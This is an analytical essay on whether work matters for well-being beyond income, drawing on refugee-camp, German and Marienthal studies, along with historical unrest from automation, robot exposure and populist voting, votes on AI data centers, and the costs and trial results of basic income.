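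Hussam and colleagues picked five people in each of 149 blocks of the camps and randomly assigned the blocks to one of three groups for eight weeks. In 33 blocks, people received 50 taka (about $0.60) a week for answering a short survey. In another 33, they received 450 taka ($5.30) a week for the same survey. In the other 83, they earned an average of 450 taka a week by working. An income of 450 taka was enough to at least double a refugee's weekly consumption.

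Workers went around the block four times a day and marked on picture sheets what fifteen neighbors were doing, such as napping, eating or sitting at a tea stall. This took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. Staff checked the sheets and could withhold pay for bad work. They also told workers that aid organizations would use the information to provide better services, so the workers had some reason to think the job was useful.

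The index of well-being combined seven measures (depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability). Compared with the first group, work raised the index by 0.21 and cash alone by 0.06, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Workers were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed. The severity of their depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for refugee mothers in the same camps who had a year of weekly counseling. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, and a wish to please their employer is unlikely to explain those scores.

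After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers another week of work and asked for the lowest pay they would accept. About 70 percent were willing to work for nothing. When the researchers offered these people 200 taka, roughly an average refugee's savings, to answer a short survey instead, most still chose to work for free. Hussam and colleagues give the share of all workers who turned down the money as 55 percent in their detailed results but 66 percent in their summary.

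They also looked for the reason, but their conclusions here are more tentative because they had not designed the experiment to separate the possible causes. The results did not support some of Jahoda's explanations. Giving workers a calendar of their workdays made no difference, and people who had been especially idle before didn't benefit more than others. The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families. Men rated themselves higher when they worked but somewhat lower when they received the same money without the job, while women rated themselves higher in both cases.

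This is the best evidence for protecting work because it compares a job directly with an equal payment. But the difference between men and women suggests that the men benefited partly because a job let them meet an expectation that they provide for their families, and such expectations can change.

### Would the result hold in a rich country?

A laid-off accountant with a generous basic income could take a course, join a club or start a business. The refugees, who lived under strict limits on travel, could do very little of this and often spent hours a day completely idle. Almost any organized activity, paid or not, might have helped them. The experiment couldn't test this because it had no group doing unpaid work.

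The payments were also small and lasted only eight weeks. They couldn't give anyone the security of an income for life, so the experiment probably understates what a permanent payment would do. And the job was unusually pleasant, with short hours and a kind employer. *Staying Down with the Joneses* (Howley and Knight, 2021) cites Australian research in which people in the worst jobs, with low control, little security and unfair pay, had mental health as bad as or worse than that of unemployed people.

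One reason to expect a similar result in richer places is that extra money should matter most to people who have almost none, yet even in the camps a job did more good than the cash. Someone whose basic needs are met might gain even less from another payment. This makes the experiment hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the accountant would be as badly off without a job as the refugees were.

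### People who stop being unemployed without getting a job

Retirement tests the opposite explanation, that the harm comes from the expectation to work. An unemployed person who retires still has no job, but nobody expects her to look for one any more.

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, used a German survey that followed the same people from year to year between 1984 and 2009. They compared 696 people who retired after long-term unemployment with 2,115 who retired from a job. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average life satisfaction of the unemployed rose from 6.12 to 6.47 in the year they retired, while that of the employed barely changed, from 7.17 to 7.16. For comparison, their summary on VoxEU puts the effect of getting married at about 0.2 points.

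Higher income explains little of the gain in well-being when unemployed people retire. Their incomes rose by about 6 percent, but the gain in well-being remained after the researchers accounted for changes in income and health. Few of them can have retired because they suddenly felt better, since German rules made many of them retire as soon as they qualified for a pension.

The result clearly favors loosening the tie, because people felt better without getting any of the five things on Jahoda's list except, perhaps, a recognized place in society. But there are possible explanations besides changed expectations. A pension is more secure than unemployment benefits, and a pensioner no longer has to satisfy the employment office or face rejection by employers. People who had been looking for work shortly before they retired seem to have gained the most, which relief from a miserable job search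 explains about as well as relief from the social norm of working.

Among people without earlier spells of unemployment, men gained about 0.4 points compared with similar men who retired from a job, while women gained almost nothing. Hetschko and colleagues think this supports their explanation, because men face a stronger expectation to have a job.

Retirement narrowed the gap in life satisfaction between unemployed and employed people by about a third, from 1.05 points to 0.69. The remaining gap may not be a lasting effect of unemployment, since the unemployed were also poorer, less healthy and less educated. After adjusting for such differences, Hetschko and colleagues found that the unemployed returned to the level of satisfaction they had reported before losing their jobs. They conclude that most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment comes from a damaged identity.

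Their findings are hard to combine with those from the camps because the two groups were harmed in different ways. Long-term unemployed Germans were much less satisfied with their lives, but according to an earlier study by Knabe and others, their mood over an ordinary day was about as good as that of people with jobs. They felt sadder during any given activity but spent more of the day on things they enjoyed. In the camps, cash raised life satisfaction about as reliably as work did, but work did more to reduce depression and stress and to raise self-worth. The Germans seem to have suffered mainly when they judged their lives as a whole, while the refugees needed something to improve their days. A change in social expectations might therefore help the Germans much more than the refugees.

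### Unemployment hurts less where it is common

If the expectation to work causes much of the harm, unemployment should be easier to bear where many people are unemployed. *Unemployment As A Social Norm* (Clark, 2001) tested this with seven years of data from a British household survey. Unemployed people reported better well-being when unemployment was higher in their region, and when their partner or others in their household were out of work. The pattern was much stronger for men.

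Howley and Knight found the same in English neighborhoods between 2009 and 2018. The gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people was much smaller in areas with high unemployment, especially for men and people over 45. Even there, unemployed people had lower well-being than their neighbors with jobs.

A smaller happiness gap between employed and unemployed people doesn't always mean that the unemployed feel better. *Unemployment as a Social Norm in Germany* reports that the gap among men narrowed as unemployment in their region rose, mostly because employed men became less happy, presumably out of fear for their own jobs. Unemployed men were less affected. There was no such difference among German women.

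Unemployed neighbors may also help for reasons unrelated to norms. Someone who loses her job in a town with many unemployed people has company during the day, whereas in a busy suburb everybody she knows would be at work. She may also blame herself less, because jobs are obviously scarce.

More direct measures of the norm give mixed results. Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive treated votes for lower unemployment benefits as a sign of a strong work ethic, and found that unemployed people were less satisfied where more of their neighbors had voted that way. But a comparison of 45 countries, which Howley and Knight also describe, found that a strong work norm lowered the well-being of retired people and of disabled men without jobs, relative to people with jobs. It did not find this effect for unemployed people. The result for retired people is evidence against Hetschko and colleagues' assumption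 that the norm stops applying when people retire.

On balance, these studies support loosening the tie, since how much joblessness hurts seems to depend partly on what other people are doing. But in Clark's data, the people whose well-being fell most when they lost a job were somewhat more likely to look for another and less likely to stay unemployed. If joblessness became painless, fewer people would search, which would be a serious problem only in an economy that still needed their work.

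### How much work is enough?

Someone might get most of the benefit of a job by working far less than a full week. A 2019 study by Daiga Kamerāde, Brendan Burchell and their coauthors used a household survey that followed about 71,000 British adults between 2009 and 2018. When people without a job began working eight hours a week or less, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30 percent on average. Longer hours brought no clear further improvement. This agrees surprisingly well with the finding on the refugees, who worked seven and a half hours a week.

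If eight hours are enough, five people could share one 40-hour job and all get the psychological benefit. None of them could live on a fifth of a salary, so they would need another source of income. The finding supports preserving access to work while making income depend less on it, much as Keynes's fifteen-hour week would have done.

The British study was observational, and people who take a small job may already be recovering from whatever kept them out of work. One day of work a week can't give much structure to the other six, which suggests that people benefit from counting as employed as well as from the work itself. They might benefit less if everyone had such a job and it carried no status.

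Lottery winners show what happens when people receive money and remain free to work. Because chance decides who wins, researchers can compare big winners with similar players who won little or nothing. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. The big winners were more satisfied with their lives for more than a decade after winning, but the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were much smaller.

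In earlier research, Cesarini, Lindqvist, Östling and another coauthor found that lottery winners worked only a little less after winning. Their yearly earnings fell by about 1 percent of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 would earn roughly $1,000 less a year. These results give some support to loosening the tie between work and income, because money people hadn't earned did them no visible harm. But most winners kept their jobs, and so kept whatever standing their jobs gave them. The results are therefore better evidence on a basic income in an economy with plenty of work than in one without it.

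### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Ninety years after the original study, Marienthal became the site of an experiment in guaranteed jobs. It is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl, where the regional employment service offered a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. The program ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Participants trained for about eight weeks, then took either a subsidized job with an ordinary employer or a job in a new social enterprise, which did carpentry, tailoring, gardening and renovation. One man of 60, who had sent out more than 600 applications in three years, went to work on an archive of Marienthal's history.

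Refusing a job carried no penalty, but everyone who received an offer accepted it. This is good evidence that people wanted the jobs, though the jobs also paid more than unemployment benefits.

Kasy and Lehner randomly split the first 62 participants into two groups, one of which started four months after the other. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when only the first was working. The table covers the 43 people who answered these questions. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column gives the probability of a gain at least this large if the program had no effect.

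| Benefit | Waiting | In the program | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | 6% |
| Social interaction | 0.57 | 0.65 | 12% |
| Collective purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.72 | 17% |

Overall well-being rose too, from 0.58 to 0.73. Anxiety, depression and people's own rating of their social status did not clearly change. The experiment had so few people that it could easily have missed moderate effects, and some people in the program's first group had not yet started a job.

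Financial strain improved the most, unsurprisingly, since participants had an average income of €1,280 a month and the waiting group had €888. Unlike the refugee experiment, the trial therefore doesn't separate the effects of work from those of pay. Kasy and Lehner doubt that the extra €392 explains the other gains. They cite an American trial in which cash payments brought no measurable psychological benefit, and a review of studies from poorer countries that found only a small one. The gain in social recognition does look more like an effect of work than of money, but a third group that received the same income without a job would have provided far more convincing evidence.

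The benefits lasted at least another year when participants were compared with long-term unemployed people in similar towns. By then participants also rated their social status higher than the comparison group did, although only about a third of that group answered the survey. Part of this difference had already appeared among participants still waiting to start, so the promise of a job may have been enough to make them feel better about their place in society.

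The program nearly eliminated long-term unemployment in the municipality, with no clear sign that other residents lost jobs because of it. Over three and a half years, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 in the other towns. Public spending per person was 28 percent higher, at €1,092 a month instead of €850. Most of the extra workdays were in subsidized jobs, so in an economy with permanently fewer private jobs, a government would probably have to fund such a program indefinitely.

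The trial supports protecting work, and it is some evidence that publicly funded jobs need not humiliate the people who hold them. But these participants had wanted work and couldn't find it, and the organizers carefully matched jobs to their skills and health. Such matching would be much harder for 20 million people than for 62.

### A society where few people work

In nearly all of these studies, a small number of people gained or lost work while nothing changed for those around them. Even in the English neighborhoods with the highest unemployment, most people who wanted a job had one. Suppose unemployment lowers well-being by 4 points where 5 percent of people are unemployed and by 3 points where 15 percent are. If that trend continued in a straight line, the harm would vanish at 45 percent, but data from places with 5 or 15 percent unemployment can't show whether it would. The remaining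 jobs might instead become a mark of privilege, making it feel worse to be without one than it does now.

The camps come closest to a place where hardly anyone works. Only 11 percent of the participants had worked in the previous month, although the researchers had excluded anyone with a job in the past two weeks. Having a job still made a large difference there, when it should have made little if the expectation to work fades once nobody can meet it. This counts against the hope that norms will adjust by themselves. But the refugees had lost their homes only about two years earlier, and they were poor and confined, which people in an automated economy with generous public payments would not be.

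Nearly everyone in these studies had also grown up expecting to work. A child born into a society with few jobs might never form that expectation. They might learn to get structure, company and recognition in other ways, or they might grow up without them. Finding out could take a generation, and meanwhile people who had built their lives around a job would have to live through the change.

The evidence on social standing is weaker than the evidence on well-being. Researchers mostly asked people how they felt or how they ranked themselves, and rarely asked the neighbors whether they respected the person who had lost work. People can be depressed without having lost anyone's respect, or be looked down on without caring. The claim that losing work damages people's mental health is therefore better supported than the claim that it takes away their place in society, but the argument about political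 upheaval depends on the second claim.

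## Whether automation and inequality have destabilized politics before

The last premise of the argument is that people who lose income and standing together will produce unrest or political upheaval. This doesn't follow from the harm unemployment does, since someone who feels useless may stay at home. The Depression-era studies that Lazarsfeld reviewed mostly found apathy. But machines have replaced workers before, sometimes quickly and all in one place, so researchers can check whether unrest or upheaval followed. The answer differs for violence, elections and the system of government.

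### Engels' pause

Britain during the Industrial Revolution is the closest precedent for an economy that divides owners from workers. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent but the average real wage rose by only 12 percent, according to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 accused industrialists of getting rich from their workers' misery. Labor's share of national income fell from about 60 percent to about 50, which is proportionally about as much as it has fallen in the United States since 2000. Capital's share rose from 20 percent to more than 40, partly at the expense of landowners.

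After 1840 the pattern reversed. Over the next 60 years wages rose by 123 percent and output per worker by 90 percent.

Allen explains both periods with a model in which capital and labor are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2. Inventions made workers more productive, but only if they had enough buildings and equipment, which were scarce. With an elasticity of 0.2 in the production function from the section on owners and workers, if an invention lets ten people do the work of eleven and the stock of capital stays the same, the ratio of profits to wages rises by 46 percent. Owners saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing, so the higher profits paid for more capital. By the middle of the century capital had caught up, and wages began to rise along with output. The model got the timing of this rise in wages right, although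 Allen gave it the actual income shares for only two years, 1770 and 1860.

This recovery happened because owners needed workers to operate their new capital. With full automation they wouldn't, and the pause might never end.

Economic historians still disagree about how fast wages and output grew during the Industrial Revolution. Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's sources indicate, which would make workers the winners. Allen finds neither revision convincing. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, point out that even in Clark's estimates, wages don't rise above their mid-18th-century level until the 1820s. They also cite evidence that working hours increased by 20 percent between 1760 and 1830, so hourly pay may have fallen. Men were also shorter in 1850 than in 1760, according to evidence they cite, but height is a rough guide to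 wages because crowded towns spread diseases that stunt children whatever their parents earn.

Other historians accept that wages stagnated but blame bad harvests, the wars against Napoleon and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. If they are right, machines were only part of the problem.

### Machine breaking and riots

English workers were attacking machines decades before the Luddites. Sawyers burned down a mechanical sawmill in London in 1768, and crowds rioted against machinery in Lancashire in 1779. The Luddites, the most famous machine breakers, destroyed textile machinery between 1811 and 1813. The government sent 12,000 troops against them, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's forces in Spain and Portugal in 1808. The Luddites had good reason to be afraid, because power looms eventually reduced the earnings of hand-loom weavers to bare subsistence, as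 Frey and colleagues describe.

The best evidence that machines caused violence comes from farms. The Captain Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties. They included more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities. In the second half of 1830, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm worker's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers.

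In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) located the machines by reading agricultural surveys and searching 60 regional newspapers for advertisements, such as notices of farms for sale with a thresher. Across 9,674 parishes, the chance of a riot was 26.1 percent where a machine was recorded and 13.6 percent where none was.

Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on unrest. To get around this, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with different soils. Early threshers were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes where all the soil was heavy had about half as many machines, and about half as many riots, as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, soil had made no clear difference to unrest. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots,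 and that the pattern wasn't just due to something else about wheat-growing areas.

The soil comparison implies more than six extra riots for each extra machine, which seems far too many when the average parish had 0.3 riots. The estimate is probably this high largely because many machines went unrecorded. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of them. If there were about nine machines for every one recorded, the effect is roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

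Besides the machines, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium contributed to the riots. England had an early welfare system, the Poor Laws, but it was under strain and didn't prevent the riots.

The effect of machines also depended on what else people could do for a living. It was a third as large in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing center as in the more remote half, presumably because people could leave for other jobs. It was larger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth consider these comparisons suggestive, since they couldn't use the soil method for them.

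They add that later waves of automation have mostly been slower and affected fewer people at a time. Telephone operators lost their jobs over two decades, whereas farm workers were the largest group of workers in most English counties and lost much of their winter income. The Swing riots would be a poor guide to the political effects of AI if it displaced people gradually across the whole country, but a better one if it eliminated most office jobs in a few cities within a year or two.

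### Why Britain had no revolution

The British system of government survived all this, although wages had stagnated for decades while profits soared. France and Belgium, which had far fewer machines than Britain, had revolutions in 1830, and in 1848 revolts broke out across much of Europe but not in Britain. These countries differed in many other ways, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that automation and inequality are enough to overthrow a government.

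Force is part of the explanation. The army put down the Swing riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, although the government carried out only a few of them. People could also leave for the growing towns, and millions of Britons eventually emigrated to North America and Australasia.

Parliament also made concessions. Caprettini and Voth cite research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, which found that the riots helped bring about a period of reform, including an extension of the right to vote in 1832. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites share power to prevent revolution. If this account is correct, the violence changed the regime by making Britain more democratic.

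The reform of 1832 left most workers without the vote, and their disappointment helped start Chartism, a mass movement that demanded the vote for all men. The Chartists presented a petition with more than a million signatures in 1839 and one with about three million in 1842, during a severe depression. Parliament rejected both. Soldiers killed about twenty people during an armed Chartist rising in Newport, Wales, in 1839, but most of the movement was peaceful. It faded after a third petition failed in 1848, by which time wages were rising. Later governments granted nearly everything the Chartists had asked for.

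Most of what kept Britain stable depended on demand for workers. Farm laborers moved to towns because the towns had jobs, and wages recovered because factory owners needed more people. An economy that no longer needed workers would lose both of these sources of stability, but its government could still use force.

### Robots and elections

Workers who have the vote can also use it to protest. Frey and colleagues tested whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 American presidential election. They estimated the exposure to robots of each of 722 local labor markets by combining its mix of industries with the national increase in robots per worker in each industry between 2011 and 2015. Then they measured the change in the Republican vote share between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

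Before any adjustments, a county with high exposure (75th percentile) moved toward Trump by 1.3 percentage points more than a county with low exposure (25th percentile). Adjusting for demographics, the importance of manufacturing, competition from Chinese imports and differences between states reduces the gap to about 0.4 points. Predicting exposure from the industries each area had in 1980, which recent local events can't have influenced, raises the adjusted gap to about 0.9 points.

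Frey and colleagues use the method behind the 0.9-point estimate to calculate what would have happened if the number of robots had hardly increased after 2011. They find that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency. But under the method behind the 0.4-point estimate, she would have gained only Michigan of the three, and Trump would still have won by 290 electoral votes to 248. The election was also so close that many other things could have decided it.

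Another problem is that more than 70 percent of the robots in such data are in the car industry, as Gallego and Kurer (2022) point out in their review of this research, *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*. The studies may therefore be measuring the politics of car-making towns as much as the politics of automation.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied individual voters in Western Europe. They used each voter's age, sex, education and region to estimate which jobs that person would probably have had before the robots arrived, because looking only at current jobs would miss someone who would once have built cars but now delivers food. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adding robots.

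Support for the radical right was 3.5 percentage points higher among people at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation than among those at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work. This is a big difference, since average support was only about 5 percent. But age, sex and education are also related to radical-right voting for reasons other than automation, and the result depends on how well the researchers separated out those reasons. The researchers told PsyPost that automation is only one of many causes.

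Most other studies have similar findings. Gallego and Kurer conclude that people who lose from new technology turn against the political establishment, and especially toward the populist right. They stress that the winners have been more numerous and have mostly supported the status quo. British workers in industries that invested in computers got gradual raises and became more likely to vote for the governing party. In German regions with many robots, new service jobs more than replaced the lost factory jobs, and people in such service jobs tend to have progressive views.

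A shift of a point or less is small, but it can help cause an electoral upheaval in a closely divided country. The effect could be much larger if AI left many people worse off and few better off.

### Lost income or lost status?

*We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) found that exposure to robots did not increase votes for left-wing parties and may have reduced votes for the mainstream left. If the affected voters mainly wanted their income back, one would expect them to support parties that promise redistribution. People at risk of automation do tend to want more redistribution, although the evidence is mixed.

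Generous benefits don't seem to reduce support for populists much either. Jane Gingrich compared countries and found that workers in routine jobs were no less likely to vote for populists where governments spent more on early retirement and services or protected jobs more strictly. Gallego and Kurer call this the only careful comparison of its kind. Supporters of cash payments have reason for caution, but none of the countries replaced everything that workers had lost, so the finding doesn't show that much larger payments would fail.

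People who turn to the radical right are often at risk of economic loss, rather than those who have lost the most. Thomas Kurer's study of Germany, Britain and Switzerland found that routine workers who still had their threatened jobs were particularly likely to vote for right-wing populists, while those who became unemployed tended not to vote. Other researchers found that automation risk was associated with radical-right voting among people who were just about managing financially, but not among those already struggling. IFOW, a British research institute, summarizes the pattern as a fear of moving down in society, with apathy among those in actual hardship.

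People who have lost both their job and their income appear less likely to take part in politics than people who fear losing them. This is some evidence against the premise that automation-driven inequality would be politically unstable. It doesn't show whether money or status matters more, because people who fear losing a job also fear losing its wage.

The case for status rests partly on surveys by Noam Gidron and Peter Hall. They found that men with little education ranked themselves lower in society in 2014 than similar men did in the late 1980s, and that people who ranked themselves lower were more likely to support the radical right. But Anelli and colleagues still found an effect of robots after adjusting for whether people felt their status was threatened. People exposed to robots also thought their finances were worse and were less likely to have permanent contracts. So unless the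 surveys measured status badly, it can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the anger may be misdirected. Voters notice immigrants and closed factories more easily than software, and politicians gain more by campaigning against foreigners than against robots. In one experiment, participants asked to choose which workers to lay off picked more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was ordinary restructuring.

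Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked about AI directly in a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. He sorted workers by what they mainly valued in their jobs, which was pay for 26 percent, a sense of purpose for about a third, the company of others for 23 percent and recognition for 17 percent. Those who mainly valued pay were the most pessimistic about AI's political effects, the most favorable to redistribution and the most eager to tear down existing political institutions.

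Workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their own industry, however, were more pessimistic and believed more strongly that the political system was "rigged". These differences were largest among people who valued purpose, company or recognition. This suggests that losing things other than pay could have its own political effects. But this is only a correlation, and people who distrust politicians may also expect the worst from AI.

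Lost or threatened income seems to explain much of the discontent. Status better explains why the discontent so often takes a nationalist form and why welfare spending hasn't calmed it. None of these studies compares people who lost only income with people who lost only status, so the claim that losing both is especially destabilizing remains untested.

### Inequality, conflict and changes of regime

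The rioters of 1830 and the voters in car-making towns had seen their own prospects get worse. But inequality can also grow while everybody gains, and the evidence that inequality itself causes conflict is mixed. In a 1996 comparison of 71 countries, Alberto Alesina and Roberto Perotti found more political instability in the more unequal ones. But James Fearon and David Laitin found in 2003 that income inequality did not help predict where civil wars had started since 1945. Poverty and weak governments were better predictors.

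Inequality is hard to measure in poor countries, where most civil wars happen, so studies could miss a real effect on civil war. Repression could also hide an effect. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that a very unequal country can look stable because the rich suppress revolts.

Inequality between ethnic groups is more clearly linked to violence. Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch found in 2011 that ethnic groups much richer or poorer than the rest of their country were more likely to be involved in civil wars. These groups already have leaders, a shared identity and often a territory. Workers who lose income to machines may have none of these, unless they live close together and lose the same kind of job at the same time, as the farm workers of 1830 did.

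Germany in the early 1930s is a frightening example of economic distress leading to a change of regime. *Climate of Hate*, a study of right-wing voting and hate crimes, cites research showing that unemployed Germans tended to vote for extreme parties, both Nazi and Communist, in 1932. In other research it describes, the pattern appeared in the elections of 1932 and 1933 but not in 1930. By mid-1933 the Nazis had abolished democracy.

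This happened during a depression in which factory owners were losing money too, so it isn't a precedent for a boom that enriches them. A government in an automated economy could have far more income to share. The United States also had very high unemployment in the 1930s and remained a democracy, which suggests that the strength of a country's institutions matters at least as much as the level of unemployment.

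### Reactions to AI

AI has so far displaced too few people for researchers to repeat any of these tests, and most of the evidence about it concerns people's fears. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* shows that forecasts of which occupations are most vulnerable disagree widely, which may be why public opinion remains unsettled. A farm worker in 1830 could see the machine that had taken his winter's work, but an accountant today can't be sure whether AI will replace her, help her or mainly affect other people. People who don't know whether AI will harm them are hard to organize into a movement.

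Warning people about automation has had little effect on their political views. Gallego and Kurer describe experiments in which information about the risk did not change views on welfare, immigration or trade. In another experiment, such information increased support for redistribution, but only when researchers also showed people a political message that presented redistribution as the remedy for inequality. Most of this research predates ChatGPT, so people may react more strongly now. Still, it suggests that the political response to AI depends a lot on whether politicians make an issue of it.

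The preprint on AI's economy also raises the danger, separate from protest, that a few technology companies will try to control their regulators. AI needs enormous amounts of computing power, which concentrates capital in these companies and gives them more reason to do so.

The political scientist Andy Hall argues that a small rise in unemployment would be enough to transform the politics of AI. Imas, summarizing the argument on Patel's podcast, put the rise at 2 percent. If that means two percentage points, more than three million additional Americans would be out of work. The Anthropic Institute's "substantial" scenario for 2030 stays below that threshold, and its "extreme" scenario goes far above it.

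The robot studies give Hall some support. The United States had about 1.7 industrial robots per thousand workers in 2015, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each additional robot eliminated about six jobs in its area. Even if every robot had this effect, they would have eliminated only about 1 percent of jobs, yet researchers can detect a difference in how people voted.

But voters can turn against a governing party without destabilizing the political system. US unemployment doubled from about 5 to 10 percent between 2007 and 2009. Americans voted out the governing party in 2008 and voted against its replacement in 2010, but the system of government stayed the same.

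On November 3, 2026, Americans voted against AI data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Opponents of the data centers complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. People object to new highways and power plants for similar reasons, so these votes don't show a revolt against automation. Jobs may have mattered indirectly, because a data center disrupts a town but employs very few people there. Some people may also have voted against AI in general because they had no chance to vote on automation itself. Researchers could test this by checking whether opposition was stronger where more people work in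 occupations exposed to automation, after adjusting for electricity prices and water shortages.

The dispute has also reached Congress. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, cites the AI Data Center Moratorium Act announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Referendums and bills like these could slow the AI industry considerably, but they are ordinary democratic politics, not a sign that democracy is breaking down.

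## Basic income and the taxes that would pay for it

A government could let automation happen and share out the proceeds, most simply by sending everyone money. Researchers have paid thousands of people a basic income for a few years at a time, and few of them stopped working. Nobody has tested the harder part, raising the money year after year in an economy where wages have dwindled.

### How the two schemes compare

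With a universal basic income (UBI), everyone receives the same payment and pays tax on whatever they earn. With a negative income tax, a household that earns nothing receives the full payment, which shrinks as earnings rise until the household starts paying tax instead. Suppose the full payment is $12,000 a year, the tax rate is 30 percent, and the negative income tax payment shrinks by 30 cents for each dollar earned.

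| Earnings | Basic income | Negative income tax | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Receives $12,000, pays nothing | Receives $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | Receives $12,000, pays $6,000 | Receives $6,000 | $26,000 |
| $40,000 | Receives $12,000, pays $12,000 | Receives and pays nothing | $40,000 |
| $80,000 | Receives $12,000, pays $24,000 | Pays $12,000 | $68,000 |

For these four households together, the basic income pays out $48,000 and collects $42,000 in tax, while the negative income tax pays out $18,000 and collects $12,000. Each has a net cost to the government of $6,000. Comparing only the payouts makes basic income look far more expensive than it is.

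The two schemes still feel different to the people who receive the money. A negative income tax depends on household income, so someone who loses her job in March may wait months for help if the tax office uses last year's return. With a basic income, she keeps receiving the same payment, and her tax bill falls when her wages stop. The rich receive a basic income too, so getting it doesn't mark anyone as poor.

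### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has roughly 270 million adults and a GDP of about $33 trillion. Paying each adult $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or just under 10 percent of GDP. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, put all American taxes at around 25 percent of GDP, so funding the scheme entirely with new taxes would raise the country's tax bill by about two fifths.

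By their figures, personal income is about 80 percent of GDP, so a flat surcharge of about 12 percent on everyone's income would cover the cost if nobody earned less because of it. Someone with $50,000 would pay about $6,000 and gain about $6,000 overall, while someone with $200,000 would pay about $24,500 and lose about $12,500 overall. People would break even at the average income per adult, about $98,000, and most adults have less than that.

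A government could also save money by abolishing existing benefits, but this would hurt some of the people who most need help. A disabled person who now gets $1,500 a month would lose a third of it if a basic income of $1,000 a month replaced their benefits. That amount is also below the federal poverty line for someone who lives alone, so it would work much better as a supplement to wages than as a replacement for them.

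### What recipients did about work

No country has a permanent UBI, although Alaska pays residents a smaller yearly dividend from a public fund. The best evidence comes from four recent experiments.

| Place | Payment | Recipients | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month for 3 years | 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 | 2,000 similar people who got $50 a month |
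| Finland | €560 a month for 2 years | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | Other unemployed people on the usual benefits |
| Germany | €1,200 a month for 3 years | 107 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone | 1,580 similar people |
| Kenya | About $22.50 a month for 12 years | Every adult in the chosen villages | Villages without payments |

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the American recipients in this trial, which the nonprofit OpenResearch organized, worked somewhat less. Their labor force participation fell by 3.9 percentage points relative to the comparison group, and they worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners cut back about as much. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by 29 cents.

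Recipients stayed out of work a little longer between jobs, but Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in their pay or working conditions, even though the trial was large enough to detect a small one. Supporters had hoped that people with a financial cushion would hold out for better jobs.

*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a German trial that found no change in employment. Recipients reported working about 1.3 hours less a week, and about 3 percent moved to part-time jobs, though that shift could be due to chance. The trial had too few recipients to rule out a fall in employment of up to five percentage points, so it doesn't contradict the American result.

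The two trials also imply similar, modest losses of government revenue. The German government lost about €90 in taxes and social insurance for every €1,200 recipients received, or 7.5 percent, although this estimate is imprecise too. If the American households would have paid 25 percent tax on their lost income, the government lost about 7 cents for each dollar of payments.

Finland's trial mainly tested a change in rules, because the recipients were already on unemployment benefits of a similar size. They could keep the €560 if they found a job, and they got it whether or not they were looking for one. Employment didn't change in the first year, according to Kela's *Basic income experiment* (2020), a summary by the agency that ran the trial. The University of Helsinki's *The basic income experiment in Finland yields surprising results* reports that recipients worked six days more than other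 unemployed people in the second year. But the government tightened the rules for ordinary benefits that year, which affected the two groups differently. The results give little support to the view that benefit rules keep the unemployed out of work, or to the view that only the rules make them look for it.

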